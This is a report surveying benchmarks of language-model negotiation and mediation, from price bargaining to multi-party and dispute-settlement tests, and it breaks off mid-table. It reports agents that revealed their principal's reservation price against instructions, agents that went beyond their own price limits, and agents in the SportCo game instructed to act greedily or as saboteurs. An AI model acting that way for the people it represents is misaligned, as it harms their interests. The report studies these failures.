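An agent's score is the fraction of feasible negotiations it closes multiplied by its surplus per deal, which is its share of the available surplus when it reaches agreement. An agent that closes 90% of feasible negotiations and gets half of the surplus each time scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. One that closes all of them for 40% of the surplus scores 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40. The first agent could improve on either factor, but the second can improve only by getting a larger share.

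Three other measures cover faults that surplus can hide:

- The *false agreement rate* is the share of no-deal negotiations that nevertheless end in a deal.
- *Belief error* compares the agent's stated guesses about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance with the truth. It runs from 0 for perfect guesses to 1.
- The *critical violation rate* is the share of negotiations in which the agent offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, goes outside the permitted price range or makes an invalid move.

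In spring 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 recent language models and, as a weaker reference, GPT-4o mini from 2024. They also tested three simple rules, which concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Surplus efficiency | Deal rate | Surplus per deal | Belief error | Critical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.222 | 0% |
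| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.228 | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.237 | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.212 | 1.50% |
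| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.251 | 0% |
| Concede 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | – | 0% |
| Concede 10% | 0.290 | 94.5% | 0.307 | – | 0% |
| Concede 1% | 0.273 | 92.2% | 0.296 | – | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are effectively tied for first, since the margins of error on their surplus efficiency overlap. GLM-5.1 won more per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost more deals and occasionally broke the rules. Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model but the lowest surplus efficiency of the twelve recent models. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts but ranked only ninth in surplus efficiency.

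All three simple rules beat GPT-4o mini but no other model. The best rule earned about twice as much surplus as GPT-4o mini, which failed to close nearly half of the feasible deals.

In the no-deal regime, only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6 Plus, reached a false agreement, and it did so once. False agreements are rare partly because the simulated counterpart never breaks its own limit, so one can happen only if the agent breaks its limit by enough to reach the counterpart's. GLM-5.1 made some offers beyond its limit, but none led to a deal. An agent that haggles pointlessly until the tenth round also gets the same score as one that sees the problem and leaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore record who ended each negotiation, and the models differ widely in how often they ended it themselves.

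The comparison between families showed that all 13 models earned less surplus from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance than from those with a neutral tone. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine of the models. Accurate information should help, or at worst make no difference, but Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

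The researchers also measured some of these differences in money. In a set of 192 trading scenarios with resale values and costs, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592 and the best simple rule made $48,776. Claude missed 29% of the possible profit, compared with 50% for the rule and 80% for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers chained such trades and charged the agents running costs, GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, but four are too few to distinguish bad bargaining from bad luck.

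### Supplying the missing information

The scores show where an agent loses surplus. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues have the same agent repeat the negotiations with more information. In the first repetition, the agent receives the correct beliefs every round, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden facts given what has happened so far. In the second, it receives the hidden facts themselves. The researchers also calculate a reference policy, a program that uses the simulator's rules and the correct beliefs to pick the best move.

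Suppose an agent gains 60 on average without help, 63 with the correct beliefs and 75 with the true facts, while the reference policy gains 80. Its shortfall of 20 then has three parts:

- *Inference* is 63 − 60 = 3, the gain from correcting the agent's beliefs.
- *Uncertainty* is 75 − 63 = 12, the further gain from replacing probabilities with the truth.
- *Control* is 80 − 75 = 5, the part that remains when the agent knows everything about the counterpart and still does worse than the reference policy.

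For GPT-4o mini, control made up 98% of the shortfall. Telling it the counterpart's limit barely helped, because it could not use the information effectively. Claude Opus 4.6's shortfall was 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% control, and Grok 4.20's was 18% inference and 82% uncertainty.

A large uncertainty part means that the agent bargains well when told the hidden facts and poorly when it has only probabilities. Missing information alone doesn't explain the lower score, because the reference policy doesn't know the hidden facts either and scores higher with the same correct beliefs that the agent received in the first repetition. Practice at deciding under uncertainty would therefore be a more promising remedy than practice at reading the counterpart.

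The three parts always add up to the whole shortfall, but some can be negative. For Claude Opus 4.7, inference accounted for 1% of the shortfall and uncertainty for 130%, which leaves −31% for control. This means the model outperformed the reference policy when given the true facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to the coarse grid of prices and types used in the policy's calculations. Another reason is that an agent with the true facts knows more than the policy does. The control part can therefore understate how badly an agent uses what it knows.

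The inference part can also be negative. GPT-4o mini's was −6%, so giving it the correct beliefs made it slightly worse. An agent may not know how to turn a list of probabilities into a price, or the extra text may distract it. A small inference part therefore doesn't prove that the agent's own beliefs were good. In fact, the recent models' beliefs did not become more accurate as the talks went on, even though each round gave them more evidence.

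### What the reference policy is optimal for

The reference policy works backwards from the tenth and last round, where the expected gain from accepting, leaving or making each possible offer is easy to calculate. It uses those values to calculate the best move in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. After every reply, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

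Each of these steps uses the simulator's exact probabilities, so the result is the best policy only for this counterpart, this deadline and this distribution of hidden facts. The policy can make extreme offers during the grace period, when the counterpart is certain not to leave, but a real supplier may hang up after the first one. The policy also receives the tone of each message as a label, whereas the agent has to infer it from the words. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 76% of the policy's surplus efficiency therefore compares it with the best play against a known program, and is little evidence of how close it comes to a good human negotiator.

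### When delay costs money

TERMS-Bench imposes a deadline in its main test but does not penalize agents for using the rounds before it. Liang and Xu do penalize delay. They have two language models play a game with a known theoretical solution, in which a retailer is buying goods from a manufacturer. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. The retailer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

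Each side also has a discount factor, known to both agents, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each further round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the same deal in the first, while with a factor of 0.4 it is worth only 16%.

Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and both sides update their beliefs based on the offers they see. The results below come from 2,160 negotiations in which each of the nine models played against itself.

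| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Discounting for delay changes the models' ranking as well as their average score. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus before discounting but 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, also achieved 98.7% before discounting but 79.3% after, because it took only 2.45 rounds.

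How much of this loss a firm would suffer depends on how much each round of bargaining reduces the deal's value. Liang and Xu chose the discount factors and describe the discounted score as a stress test. Two language models can exchange three offers in seconds, so for an ordinary purchase the 95.4% is probably closer to the truth. The discounted figure matters more if a manager has to approve every offer or if a rival might buy the goods in the meantime.

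Although both sides were language models, the known solution helps to locate some faults. In that solution, a seller who moves first proposes a contract that the high-demand buyer will accept and the low-demand buyer will reject, so the seller learns the demand from the reply. When the models were sellers, their opening offers averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two demand levels. Liang and Xu link the extra rounds to this habit of opening at the average. Of the 4.56 percentage points of surplus that the models lost before discounting, they attribute 2.89 to poor contract terms, 1.11 to failed deals, and 0.56 to deals in which one side lost money.

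The results of a test of limits depend heavily on how the agent learns its limit. TERMS-Bench gives the agent its reservation value as a number, and GPT-4o mini had no critical violations there. In the supply-chain game, the buyer had to work out its limit by estimating revenue from uncertain demand. There, 36.2% of GPT-4o mini's negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, despite an instruction to reject such contracts. Across all models, 79% of the loss-making cases involved a buyer that overestimated the revenue. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, signed no loss-making contracts when they played against themselves.

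### Selling at the first price

A high deal rate can come from an opening offer that is far too generous. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sell packages of optional extras for a Mercedes sedan to simulated buyers. The seller knows the package's list price and cost and some general facts about the buyer, such as age and income band, but not the buyer's willingness to pay, patience or taste. The seller has up to five rounds and scores the agreed price minus the cost, or zero if there is no deal.

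| Seller | Deal rate | Profit per deal | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 72.7% | $20,328 | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,816 | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $11,392 | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,988 | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The best language model barely beat random offers, and the other two did worse. Kimi K2.6 ended all 7,500 of its negotiations in the first round, and the other two models did so in nearly all of theirs.

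Lei's price list can be used to estimate what the models charged. If every option is equally likely, the average package has a list price of about $13,700. Lei sets the cost at half the list price, so selling at list price would earn about $6,850, close to DeepSeek's profit per deal. The concession rule opens at 2.2 times the list price and never goes below 1.1 times, and its profit per deal corresponds to a price of roughly twice the list price.

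So the simulated buyers will often pay double the public list price for paint and wheels. A real customer would probably go to another dealer, so DeepSeek's behaviour, which looks like a serious failure in this benchmark, would look fairly normal in a showroom. Kimi's behaviour is harder to defend because, by the same estimate, it sold at about 17% below list price before the buyer had asked for a discount.

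These models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have hurt their performance. In a trial of 100 negotiations with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro also settled in the first round and averaged $5,232 in profit. A longer explanation of the task didn't help either, and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit to $4,143.

### Measuring the shape of concessions

Another way to look behind the final price is to study the path of offers that led to it. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit a curve to each side's offers:

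*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the price offered. Tanh gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The middle of the curve is at price *d*, and the offers can move by up to 2|*b*| in total. A larger *a* makes the move more sudden, and *c* helps set when it happens.

*Burstiness* multiplies *a* by *b*, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and so measures how fast the negotiator concedes at the steepest point. The *Concession-Rigidity Index* measures how much of the negotiation lies outside the steep part. That part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns, so in a negotiation of *T* turns the index is

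1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*)

In a six-turn negotiation, a concession has an index of 0.8 if it is concentrated in 1.2 turns and 0.2 if it is spread over 4.8 turns.

Shah and colleagues applied the measures to a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They compared existing records of human negotiations with 100 negotiations by each of four small OpenAI models, each playing against itself. The people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no surplus. The rigidity index was 0.64 for human buyers and 0.008 for GPT-4.1 mini as a buyer, which means the model spread its concessions across the whole negotiation.

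But this difference doesn't explain the price. A buyer that keeps conceding should pay more, yet GPT-4.1 mini's buyers got the best price possible. The messages contain a better explanation, which an analysis of prices alone would miss. Sellers running on three of the four models, including GPT-4.1 mini, often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions.

The measures also have technical problems. Shah and colleagues define the rigidity index a second way, as the share of turns in which a negotiator repeats an offer or refuses to concede. A negotiator that never moves scores 1 by this definition, but the formula has no meaningful value for it because the curve has no steep part to measure. For very gradual concessions, the formula gives a negative number, although the index is supposed to run from 0 to 1. The negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, which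 is very little data for fitting a curve with four adjustable numbers.

A more revealing test changed each side's bargaining power. Shah and colleagues told some sellers that they had a good alternative and plenty of time, and others that they had a poor alternative and little time. With details of the house included, GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in both cases, and GPT-4.1 nano's was $235,000 in both. The median for o4-mini was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, although a stronger seller should get a higher price. The models had the relevant information but did not use it sensibly, much like GPT-4o mini when Zhang and colleagues told it the counterpart's type.

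Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. But they tested only four small models from one company, which is weak evidence, and the wide range of scores in TERMS-Bench counts against their conclusion.

### Do faults found in a simulator matter with people?

A program that follows formulas is a poor imitation of a person. Zhang and colleagues based theirs on research about first offers, concessions and deadlines, but they did not fit it to records of real negotiations and do not present it as a model of human behaviour. Its most important omission is persuasion, because its formulas for accepting and making offers depend on prices, time and the counterpart's hidden facts, but not on the agent's arguments. An agent would therefore gain nothing by explaining convincingly why its price is fair, or by pretending to be desperate, which raised payoffs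 in NegotiationArena.

An agent that offers a price beyond its own limit fails its principal whether or not the counterpart is realistic, as does a buyer that miscalculates its revenue or a seller that gives away its reservation price. Other findings depend on the simulator. Conceding in response to a warm message is a mistake when the warmth has no effect on the counterpart's prices, but it may be sensible with a supplier who will remember the concession next year. Lei's dollar figures generalize least, because they depend on buyers who will pay twice the list price.

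To check whether their results hold in a different setting, Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products and retested 11 of the models. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The loss from informative messages shrank for every model, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents a more reliable guide than the counterpart's tone. The ranking was therefore robust to different prices, but the counterpart was the same program as before, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with people.

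Human counterparts could not simply replace the program, though. Splitting a shortfall into inference, uncertainty and control requires repeating the same negotiation with different information, and a person who has already bargained over a camera will not behave the same way the second time. People also cannot report exactly which offers they would have accepted. It is better to use a simulator to find a suspected fault, correct it, and then test whether the corrected agent gets better terms from people. Lei also recommends the more basic check of comparing how often simulated and human buyers accept, make counter-offers and walk away. Records of human bargaining like those from the house sale could provide the human data.

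## Can bargaining among several parties and the settling of disputes be measured?

In a two-party negotiation, either side can block a deal. With three or more parties, the rules may let some of them make a deal without the others. An agent then has to work out whose support it needs and who might unite against it, and a benchmark needs a rule for whether a deal that harms one party counts as a success.

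### What a third party changes

Suppose three partners are dividing $100 by majority vote. Ana and Ben form a *coalition*, a group that acts together, and plan to take $50 each, leaving Cem with nothing. Cem can offer Ana $60 and keep $40, which both of them prefer. Ben can then offer Cem $50. The bidding can continue indefinitely because any two partners can vote to split whatever the third would get.

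If Ana has a veto, no division can pass without her. Ben and Cem then have to compete to cast the other vote she needs, and Ana can end up with nearly everything. If the vote must be unanimous, all three have a veto, so each can block a division that suits the other two.

Voting rules also weaken the protection that a walk-away value gives. If the others don't need a party's vote, they can pass a deal that leaves it below its walk-away value, even if it votes against every bad deal. That party may then be wise to support a mediocre deal to prevent a worse one.

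### Six parties and a sports complex

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scoreable game used to teach negotiation. A company, SportCo, wants to build a sports complex, and a second party provides the budget. The other parties include an environmental league, a labour union and neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists.

The six parties negotiate over five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party can get up to 100 points and has a private minimum score. A deal passes if at least five parties, including SportCo and the funder, reach their minimum.

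Only 55 of the 720 deals pass, and only 12 satisfy all six parties. The other 43 leave one party below its minimum, which is the value it would get with no agreement, but the benchmark still counts them as successes.

SportCo's agent opens by proposing its preferred deal. The agents then take 24 turns in a partly random order. On each turn, an agent reasons in private and then publicly supports a deal or proposes another. Finally, SportCo's agent names one deal, and only that deal determines the outcome.

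The table shows results for models from 2023 and 2024. In each row, the same model played all six parties.

| Model | Final deal passes | Final deal satisfies all six | Proposals below the proposer's own minimum | Messages revealing private scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 21% | 4% | 2% |
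| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% | 13% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% | 19% | 25% |

GPT-4 passed the most deals, but in 48% of its games the final deal left one party worse off than no agreement. When GPT-3.5 played SportCo and GPT-4 played everyone else, the pass rate fell from 81% to 50%. Raising the parties' minimum scores until only 17 deals could pass lowered GPT-4's pass rate to 30%.

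The reasoning instructions mattered just as much. GPT-4 passed a deal in 25% of games without them, in 15% when it had to work through every step the researchers suggested, and in 81% only after they dropped two steps: calculating its scores for earlier deals and listing several candidate deals. When it listed candidates, GPT-4 tended to pick deals that scored well for itself and did less to accommodate the others.

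### Does the game require negotiation?

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested SportCo's agent playing alone. The agent read the game description and proposed a final deal without exchanging any messages. With GPT-4o mini, the deal passed in nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten when six agents negotiated. Ten games are too few to distinguish 80% from 90%, but they give no sign that talking helped.

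The description reveals much of what an agent would otherwise have to discover. For example, it says that the neighbouring cities want compensation, and the options range from $600 million to nothing, so $300 million is an easy guess. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could identify 61% of the other parties' preferred options before any negotiation began.

The other five agents also have little power. They can only try to persuade SportCo's agent, because the software casts their votes on the final deal by comparing it with their minimum scores.

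The game leaves room for value creation, but the pass rate cannot measure it. Among the passing deals, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points. García and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the game tests whether a model can find any acceptable deal, with almost no room to improve on it. They point out that 62 of the 77 passing deals in the main game are Pareto-efficient, a count that differs from the original because they corrected an error in the code. In one of the three additional games, however, only 34 of 89 passing deals are efficient.

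Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested a rule that uses no language. Each party in turn changes one issue after another, in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. This produced a passing deal in 63% of main games and satisfied all six parties in 47%, compared with 33% for GPT-4. The original paper had reported 37% and 28% for a similar rule. They could not reproduce those results because the paper didn't define the order in which parties changed the issues.

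### Which results survived the reproduction

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran 14 models on the main game and confirmed that larger models generally do better. As in the original study, agreement was easier with fewer parties or lower minimum scores. Two open models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 passed 90% and 95% of their deals, so the main game already left little room for improvement for models from early 2025.

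The ranking of models was much less stable. The table shows the share of final deals that passed in each game. GPT-4's figures come from the original study.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Main game, reworded | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

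Each figure comes from 20 games, in which a model with a true pass rate of 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%, so many of these differences may be chance. Mistral Small's fall from 80% to 0% is far too large to be chance. In half of its attempts at Game 3, it proposed a deal at some point that would have passed, but its final proposal always failed.

The researchers also tried 16 combinations of reasoning steps. GPT-4o mini's pass rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 80% to 95%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues warn that the choice of prompt could change which model scores higher. Here Qwen stayed ahead throughout, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points.

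The same model can get very different results in different studies. Llama 2 13B passed 57% of its deals in the original study and 30% in Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' reproduction, which used a compressed version. In García and colleagues' study, it failed to complete 80% of its games. Some of the weaker models' apparent failures to keep secrets were also a software problem. When a model left out the markers around its public message, the program showed its private notes to everyone and recorded a leak.

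Finally, the games are less varied than they look. All five concern construction projects, as do ten more that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original instructions. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the instructions, the generator also produced negotiations over a military budget and a conference.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs

Every agent normally has instructions to seek a compromise, but Abdelnabi and colleagues also created versions with disruptive players. A greedy agent tries to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal. A saboteur gets more than 100 points if the talks fail, and is advised to isolate one party by promoting deals that this party would oppose and others might support. Either the saboteur or the researchers choose the target.

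| Who disrupts the talks | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party other than SportCo | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy parties with interests close to SportCo's | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| SportCo is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone is greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Researchers choose the victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

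GPT-4's pass rate fell in every disrupted version, but GPT-4o mini's often rose, and its increase from 55% to 95% is too large to dismiss as chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single stubborn party may push the others to concede earlier. The clearest pattern in both models' results is that a greedy SportCo reduces agreement, which is expected because SportCo writes the final deal.

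A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that a group can resist a bad actor. The parties' individual scores are more informative. In both studies, the greedy agent kept more for itself and a saboteur's assigned victim got less. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that targeted sabotage worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of SportCo and the funder, because the three then formed a coalition that held both vetoes.

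### Commitments that cannot be withdrawn

The outcome of the sports-complex game depends on one final deal. Humanitarian negotiators and climate diplomats more often build an agreement from many small deals, each of which changes what the parties can still bargain over. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with this structure, designed using interviews with frontline negotiators.

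Each player has a list of actions it can commit to. Players can add commitments but never withdraw them. On each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes that they both take on up to two new commitments. The partner accepts if it expects to be no worse off. Together, the players' commitments fulfil shared goals, which some players may want and others may dislike.

The players receive their payoffs only after the last turn. Each player's payoff is

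*r* = Σ *u*(*g*) × *s*(*g*)

where *u*(*g*) is the value of goal *g* to that player, which can be negative, and *s*(*g*) is how far the commitments fulfil the goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a goal is worth 20 points and needs four commitments, of which the players have made three. If the goal is linear, it pays 15. If it is all-or-nothing, it pays 0, so a player may have to accept several costly commitments before seeing any benefit.

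A program generates the games and can vary the number of players, actions and goals, how similar the players' preferences are, and whether most goals help or harm the players. It also controls how many commitments each goal needs, what fraction of goals is all-or-nothing, and how closely a player's views on different goals are related.

The generator can add traps called *poison pills*. In one example, two players can jointly fulfil a goal that gives each of them 30 points. The proposer bundles it with another goal that gives the proposer 10 more points but takes 25 from the partner. The partner would still gain 5 points by accepting, but it should refuse because the proposer also wants the first goal and will probably agree to it alone later.

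Benac and colleagues tested algorithms rather than language models. Three of the algorithms differ only in how they value a half-finished set of commitments:

- The *immediate* rule values it as if the game ended now.
- The *optimistic* rule assumes that the player will get every goal it wants anyway, so it judges a new commitment only by the harm it may do.
- The *pessimistic* rule assumes that others will complete goals that hurt the player if doing so does not hurt them. It therefore worries less about adding to that harm and concentrates on securing gains.

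The table shows how much each rule changed the players' combined payoff, compared with no negotiation, in large games with strongly conflicting interests.

| Rule | Goals help and harm about equally | Mostly harmful goals | Mostly harmful goals, with poison pills | Mostly beneficial goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | +14.5 | +5.7 | −12.8 | +46.9 |
| Optimistic | −14.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 | −260.5 |
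| Pessimistic | −34.1 | −185.8 | −196.6 | +53.7 |

No rule did best everywhere. The optimistic rule avoids the poison pill because it already counts the 30 points as gained, so only the loss of 25 affects its choice. That caution can lead to very poor results when most goals are beneficial, although the figure of −260.5 has a standard error of 240 and may reflect a few extreme games.

Negotiation can leave the group worse off than no negotiation because a deal needs the consent of only two players, and the others may end up with a goal they dislike. In games with balanced goals and conflicting interests, two reinforcement-learning methods reduced the combined payoff by about 45 points, while the immediate rule raised it by 7.6.

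The "real negotiation data" in the title are position papers from a climate exercise in which participants played the roles of countries. GPT-5.2 turned the papers into games with 22 players and 45 goals. The pessimistic rule gained 26.6 points, the immediate rule gained 18.9, and the optimistic rule lost 82.7. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the pessimistic rule did better than the immediate one.

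In all these tests, the players know one another's preferences. The benchmark therefore measures how well they plan and choose partners, but not how well they persuade, bluff or find out what others want. The generator also allows hidden preferences, which would make the benchmark more useful for testing language models.

### Escalation between driving agents

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) examines what happens in negotiations that fail. One agent bargained for all the self-driving cars on a road, and another for all the human-driven cars. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In each of up to five rounds, each agent claimed a share of the road and sent a message. They reached agreement if their claims totalled no more than the whole road.

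Every round after the first reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If the talks failed, the software divided the road in proportion to the two kinds of traffic. Both agents knew this, so a breakdown was always wasteful because they could have agreed to the same division in the first round. It would have been worth about half as much again then, since four reductions of 10% leave about 66% of the original value.

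Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 trials, using 45 traffic mixes and four pairs of objectives, and varying whether the agents had background facts about traffic. The agents agreed in 750 trials (69.4%). They agreed about 30% of the time when both had aggressive objectives and almost always when both had instructions to be fair. They agreed less often (57.5%) when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, although an even split would seem the obvious solution in that case.

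The researchers define *conflict escalation* as an exchange in which one agent demands a concession or dismisses the other side's position, and the other agent responds by raising its claim. It occurred in all 330 negotiations that broke down but in only 20 of the 750 that ended in agreement (2.7%).

Much of this contrast comes from the length of the talks. An agent cannot raise its claim before it has made one, so a deal in the first round cannot include an escalation. Of the 4,958 turns in the trials, the breakdowns took up 3,300, at ten turns each, which leaves 1,658 for the 750 agreements. At two turns per round, at least 671 of the agreements must have come in the first round and at most 79 later. At least a quarter of those later agreements included an escalation.

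The association also doesn't show that escalation causes failure, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. An aggressive objective can lead an agent both to raise its claims and to reject a deal. Rising claims are also part of a breakdown itself in this game, because they move the total further above the available road.

Harsh language was a poor predictor of whether talks succeeded. After one agent demanded a concession, the other replied with a demand of its own 43% of the time in talks that succeeded and 42% in talks that failed. But the responding agent lowered the amount it claimed 52% of the time in successful talks and 24% in failed ones. Gemma 3 12B also classified the messages, so errors in its labels may have affected these figures.

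### Why a settled dispute is harder to score than a price

The driving agents have a deal when two numbers add up to 1 or less, but there is no such test for a dispute between neighbours. The neighbours may disagree about what happened, and one may want an apology more than money. Neither knows what a court would decide, so their alternatives to settling are uncertain. Even a signed settlement may be a poor result if the weaker side gave in from exhaustion or the dispute starts again a month later.

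A mediator, which helps the parties settle without taking a side, is even harder to score because it has no share of the surplus to measure. Its contribution is how much it changes the outcome, which researchers can estimate by running the same simulated dispute with and without a mediator.

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares mediated talks with a baseline of unmediated ones. It builds scenarios from real conflicts in eight domains and varies the disputants' strategies, emotional reactions and cultural identities, as well as the number of parties and the length of their history. The mediator talks to the parties, whereas in some cooperation experiments players can delegate their decisions to a mediator. An automated evaluator scores each disputed topic using only the turns that advance it.

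As a mediator, the best of eight leading models closed about a third of the gap between the consensus disputants reached on their own and full consensus. If they had reached 40% of full consensus without help, for example, the mediator would have brought them to about 60%. Performance varied sharply with the kind of disputant, so a model's average score may be a poor guide to how it would handle a particular dispute. Measuring consensus also doesn't show whether the parties found a fair solution or one side gave in.

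Mediators also have to decide when to speak. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test based on cross-cultural conflicts, models chose the right moment to intervene less than 33% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a fixed preference for intervening at certain positions in a conversation. Training on examples consistently improved the timing, which suggests the problem can be fixed. The benchmark also tracks the other person's attitude after the intervention, because a tactful message may have no effect.

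*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) relies partly on judge models to evaluate mediation in online arguments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each propose five to ten principles for each conversation. People refine the combined list, and a judge model then rates the mediation from 1 to 10. Tailored principles suit disputes that differ widely, but they make scores hard to compare, since a 7 in one conversation may reflect different standards from a 7 in another. The study also uses simulated users and a comparison with human mediators, which can show whether a highly rated message has any effect.

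*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports that its simulated mediations agree with established sociological theories. That makes the simulations more plausible, but, as with simulated buyers and sellers, the results still need checking with people. For mediation, this would require real disputes, with follow-up long enough to find out whether the parties kept to their settlement.

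## Do stronger models get people better deals?

So far, models have mostly bargained with programs or other models over goods that nobody owned. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling real belongings for the company's employees, who then exchanged the goods in person. People with a stronger model got prices that were two or three dollars better, on items that cost about $20 on average. In a later experiment with books, agents lost more from not knowing what the people they represented liked than from trading badly.

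### A market without human traders

The participants were 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions.

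The market ran on the office's Slack. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language, without the binding commands that Bergemann and colleagues use. They never consulted the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged goods based on the deals in only one all-Opus market, and they did not learn which market counted until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in that market had more than 500 listed items to trade and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

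Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each model, with the same goods to sell and the same instructions.

### What Opus gained

The table shows the estimated advantage of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

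| Outcome | Advantage of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
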